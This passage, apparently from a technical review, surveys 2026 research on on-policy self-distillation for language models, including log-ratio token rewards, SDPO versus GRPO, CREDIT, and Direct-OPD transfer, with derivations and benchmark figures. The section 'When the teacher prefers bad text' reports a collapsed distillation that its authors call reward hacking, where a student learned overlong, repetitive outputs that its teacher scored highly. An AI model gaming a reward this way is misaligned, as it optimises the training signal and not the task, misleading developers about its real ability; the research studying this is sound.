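The extra text doesn't have to contain information about the task. In *CRISP* (2026), the teacher is the same model instructed to be concise. Training on the log-ratio shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning on a set of mathematics problems by up to 56%, while accuracy rose from 93.0% to as much as 96.3%. The teacher's weights are updated at intervals, so each new teacher is more concise than the last and the reward keeps changing. *CRISP* therefore calls the reward policy-dependent, unlike the fixed reward of standard reinforcement learning. It also reports that the forward KL divergence made one model's accuracy collapse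 within about 100 steps, the opposite of what Shenfeld and colleagues found.

### A teacher that has seen feedback

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gives the teacher feedback on the student's own attempt, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It rereads the old one with the feedback in its prompt, and each possible token v at each point gets the advantage

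A(s,v) = log( π(v|s,f) / π(v|s) )

where s is the text so far and f is the feedback. GRPO, the usual alternative, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, namely the attempt's reward minus the average for the group. If all the attempts fail, GRPO's advantages are all zero and it learns nothing, while SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO had access to the text of the feedback, while GRPO had only the score, so part of the gain may come from the extra information.

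Hübotter and colleagues removed this advantage in a second test, on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt from the same batch. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across five tasks and two models. Nearly all of the difference came from chemistry. Their five-hour results for the other four tasks average 67.4% for SDPO and 67.1% for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on biology with both models. Dense token scores can therefore help a great deal without feedback text, as they did in chemistry.

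### What the extra text rewards

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what the log-ratio measures in these methods. They assume that the model's predictions with and without the feedback z both come from one joint distribution P over responses and feedback. Bayes' rule then gives

log( π(v|s,z) / π(v|s) ) = log( P(z|s,v) / P(z|s) )

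A token's score is the amount by which it makes the feedback more predictable. Adding the scores along a response cancels the intermediate terms and leaves

log P(z|x,y) − log P(z|x)

which is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback. The formula also identifies the reward. Under this assumption, the teacher is exactly the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 for the reward log P(z|x,y). Self-distillation would then be reinforcement learning on how strongly a response points to the feedback, which need not be how good the response is.

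If P(z|x,y) is read literally, the response that makes a "division by zero" error most predictable is one that divides by zero. SDPO avoids this because its prompt attributes the error to an earlier attempt and asks for a correct solution. P(z|x,y) therefore reflects how the model associates that whole prompt with a response, not the chance that running the code will cause the error.

Shen and colleagues say the joint distribution is an interpretation and training doesn't guarantee it. If it exists, averaging the teacher's probabilities over all possible feedback must give the student's probabilities. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, demonstrations raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. The average can be 42% only if the joint distribution also gives weight to other text that makes the model fail more often.

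Even where the assumption holds, a response can help predict the feedback for reasons unrelated to the question. In one programming example, "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues' correction, CREDIT, shows the teacher the same response and feedback with a different question, and subtracts a fraction of the resulting log-probability. This lowers the scores of tokens that would be likely whatever the question. CREDIT had the best overall results on science and tool-use tasks, with the clearest gains where SDPO was weak and little change where SDPO was already strong.

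### Likelihood and value

A token's score is useful for reinforcement learning if it ranks tokens by their value Q(s,v), the chance of eventual success after choosing v. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, describe a case in which a log-ratio does this. Let q₁ be the distribution of the next token among attempts that go on to succeed, and q₀ the distribution among those that go on to fail. Bayes' rule gives

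log( q₁(v|s)/q₀(v|s) ) = logit Q(s,v) − logit P(success|s)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). The right side increases with Q, so the ranking is correct. A prompt with a helpful hint and another with a misleading one produce a log-ratio of the same form, but nothing ensures that the model's predictions under the two hints match the distributions for success and failure.

In experiments on AIME 2025, a separate language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one for each attempt by gpt-oss-20b. The score based on these explanations ranked a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. Using explanations written for a different attempt at the same problem did not reliably help. Adding the score to training in five different ways gave accuracies of 24.2% to 33.9%, while GRPO with outcome rewards alone reached 64.2%.

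The results were the opposite on biology questions, where Qwen3-8B was trained with SDPO and its teacher saw the correct answer. The scores ranked correct attempts above incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, and held-out accuracy improved by 26.8 to 28.0%. The two experiments differ in model, task, extra text and training loss, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend the ranking test as a check before training, but they go too far in calling it a necessary condition for a score to rank tokens correctly. By their own analysis, a score can guide the choice of token perfectly at every point in a response and still include an arbitrary offset that depends on the text so far. These offsets don't affect the choice, but they add up along a response and could hide the difference between right and wrong solutions. A result near chance does show that the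 score isn't the exact success-and-failure log-ratio, and the poor training results are evidence against the score regardless of the test.

### When the teacher prefers bad text

A teacher model can reward text that it would never generate. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful distillation with one that collapsed, using problems from AIME 2024 to 2026.

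| | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pair: teacher | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Successful pair: student before | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Successful pair: student after | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Collapsed pair: teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Collapsed pair: student before | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Collapsed pair: student after | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

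The training loss converged normally in both cases. Before training began, the second teacher gave its highest scores to the student's overlong, repetitive responses. Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking. Leaving out responses that reached the length limit improved average accuracy by 3.08 points.

This seems to conflict with the distillation identity, since the optimal policy is the teacher and the teacher doesn't repeat itself. But the student was a small model with no fine-tuning and may have been unable to match the teacher's reasoning. It would then receive a small penalty at almost every token of an ordinary solution. Repetition is penalized at first, but once a phrase has appeared several times, the teacher also assigns high probability to its continuation, so each further token adds almost no penalty. Repetitive text may therefore have been close to the best this student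 could do under the objective, especially with updates that don't account for how it got into the loop.

Cui and colleagues also argue that successful distillation only makes existing abilities easier to elicit. Given enough attempts, the initial student could also solve every problem that the trained students solved with a valid derivation. It solved 73 problems, while two trained versions solved 65 and 63. But the comparison favours the initial student, because it received up to 1,024 attempts on the disputed problems and the trained versions had 256.

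### Which differences transfer

*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Direct-OPD's idea with many kinds of model pair. The student was always Qwen3-8B, while the two models that supply the log-ratio varied. When the two models differed by reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on a task, the student gained between 9.8 and 32.2 points. Four pairs that differed only in size gave much smaller gains, although the larger model in each pair was better at the task.

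The identity applies equally to all these pairs, so it can't explain why one reward helps and another hardly does. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on a task changes a model in a direction relevant to that task, while two models of different sizes differ in many unrelated ways. The success of supervised fine-tuning pairs also shows that a log-ratio can be useful even if no one optimised a reward.

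The reference doesn't have to be the model from which training started. A version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning, paired with the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, still improved the student by 25.9 points. That log-ratio is the sum of two parts, one for the training of the 4-billion-parameter model and one for the difference in size between the untrained models:

log( π_4B-trained/π_1.7B ) = log( π_4B-trained/π_4B ) + log( π_4B/π_1.7B )

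The four pairs suggest that differences in size alone have little effect on the student. If so, the first part would account for most of the gain.
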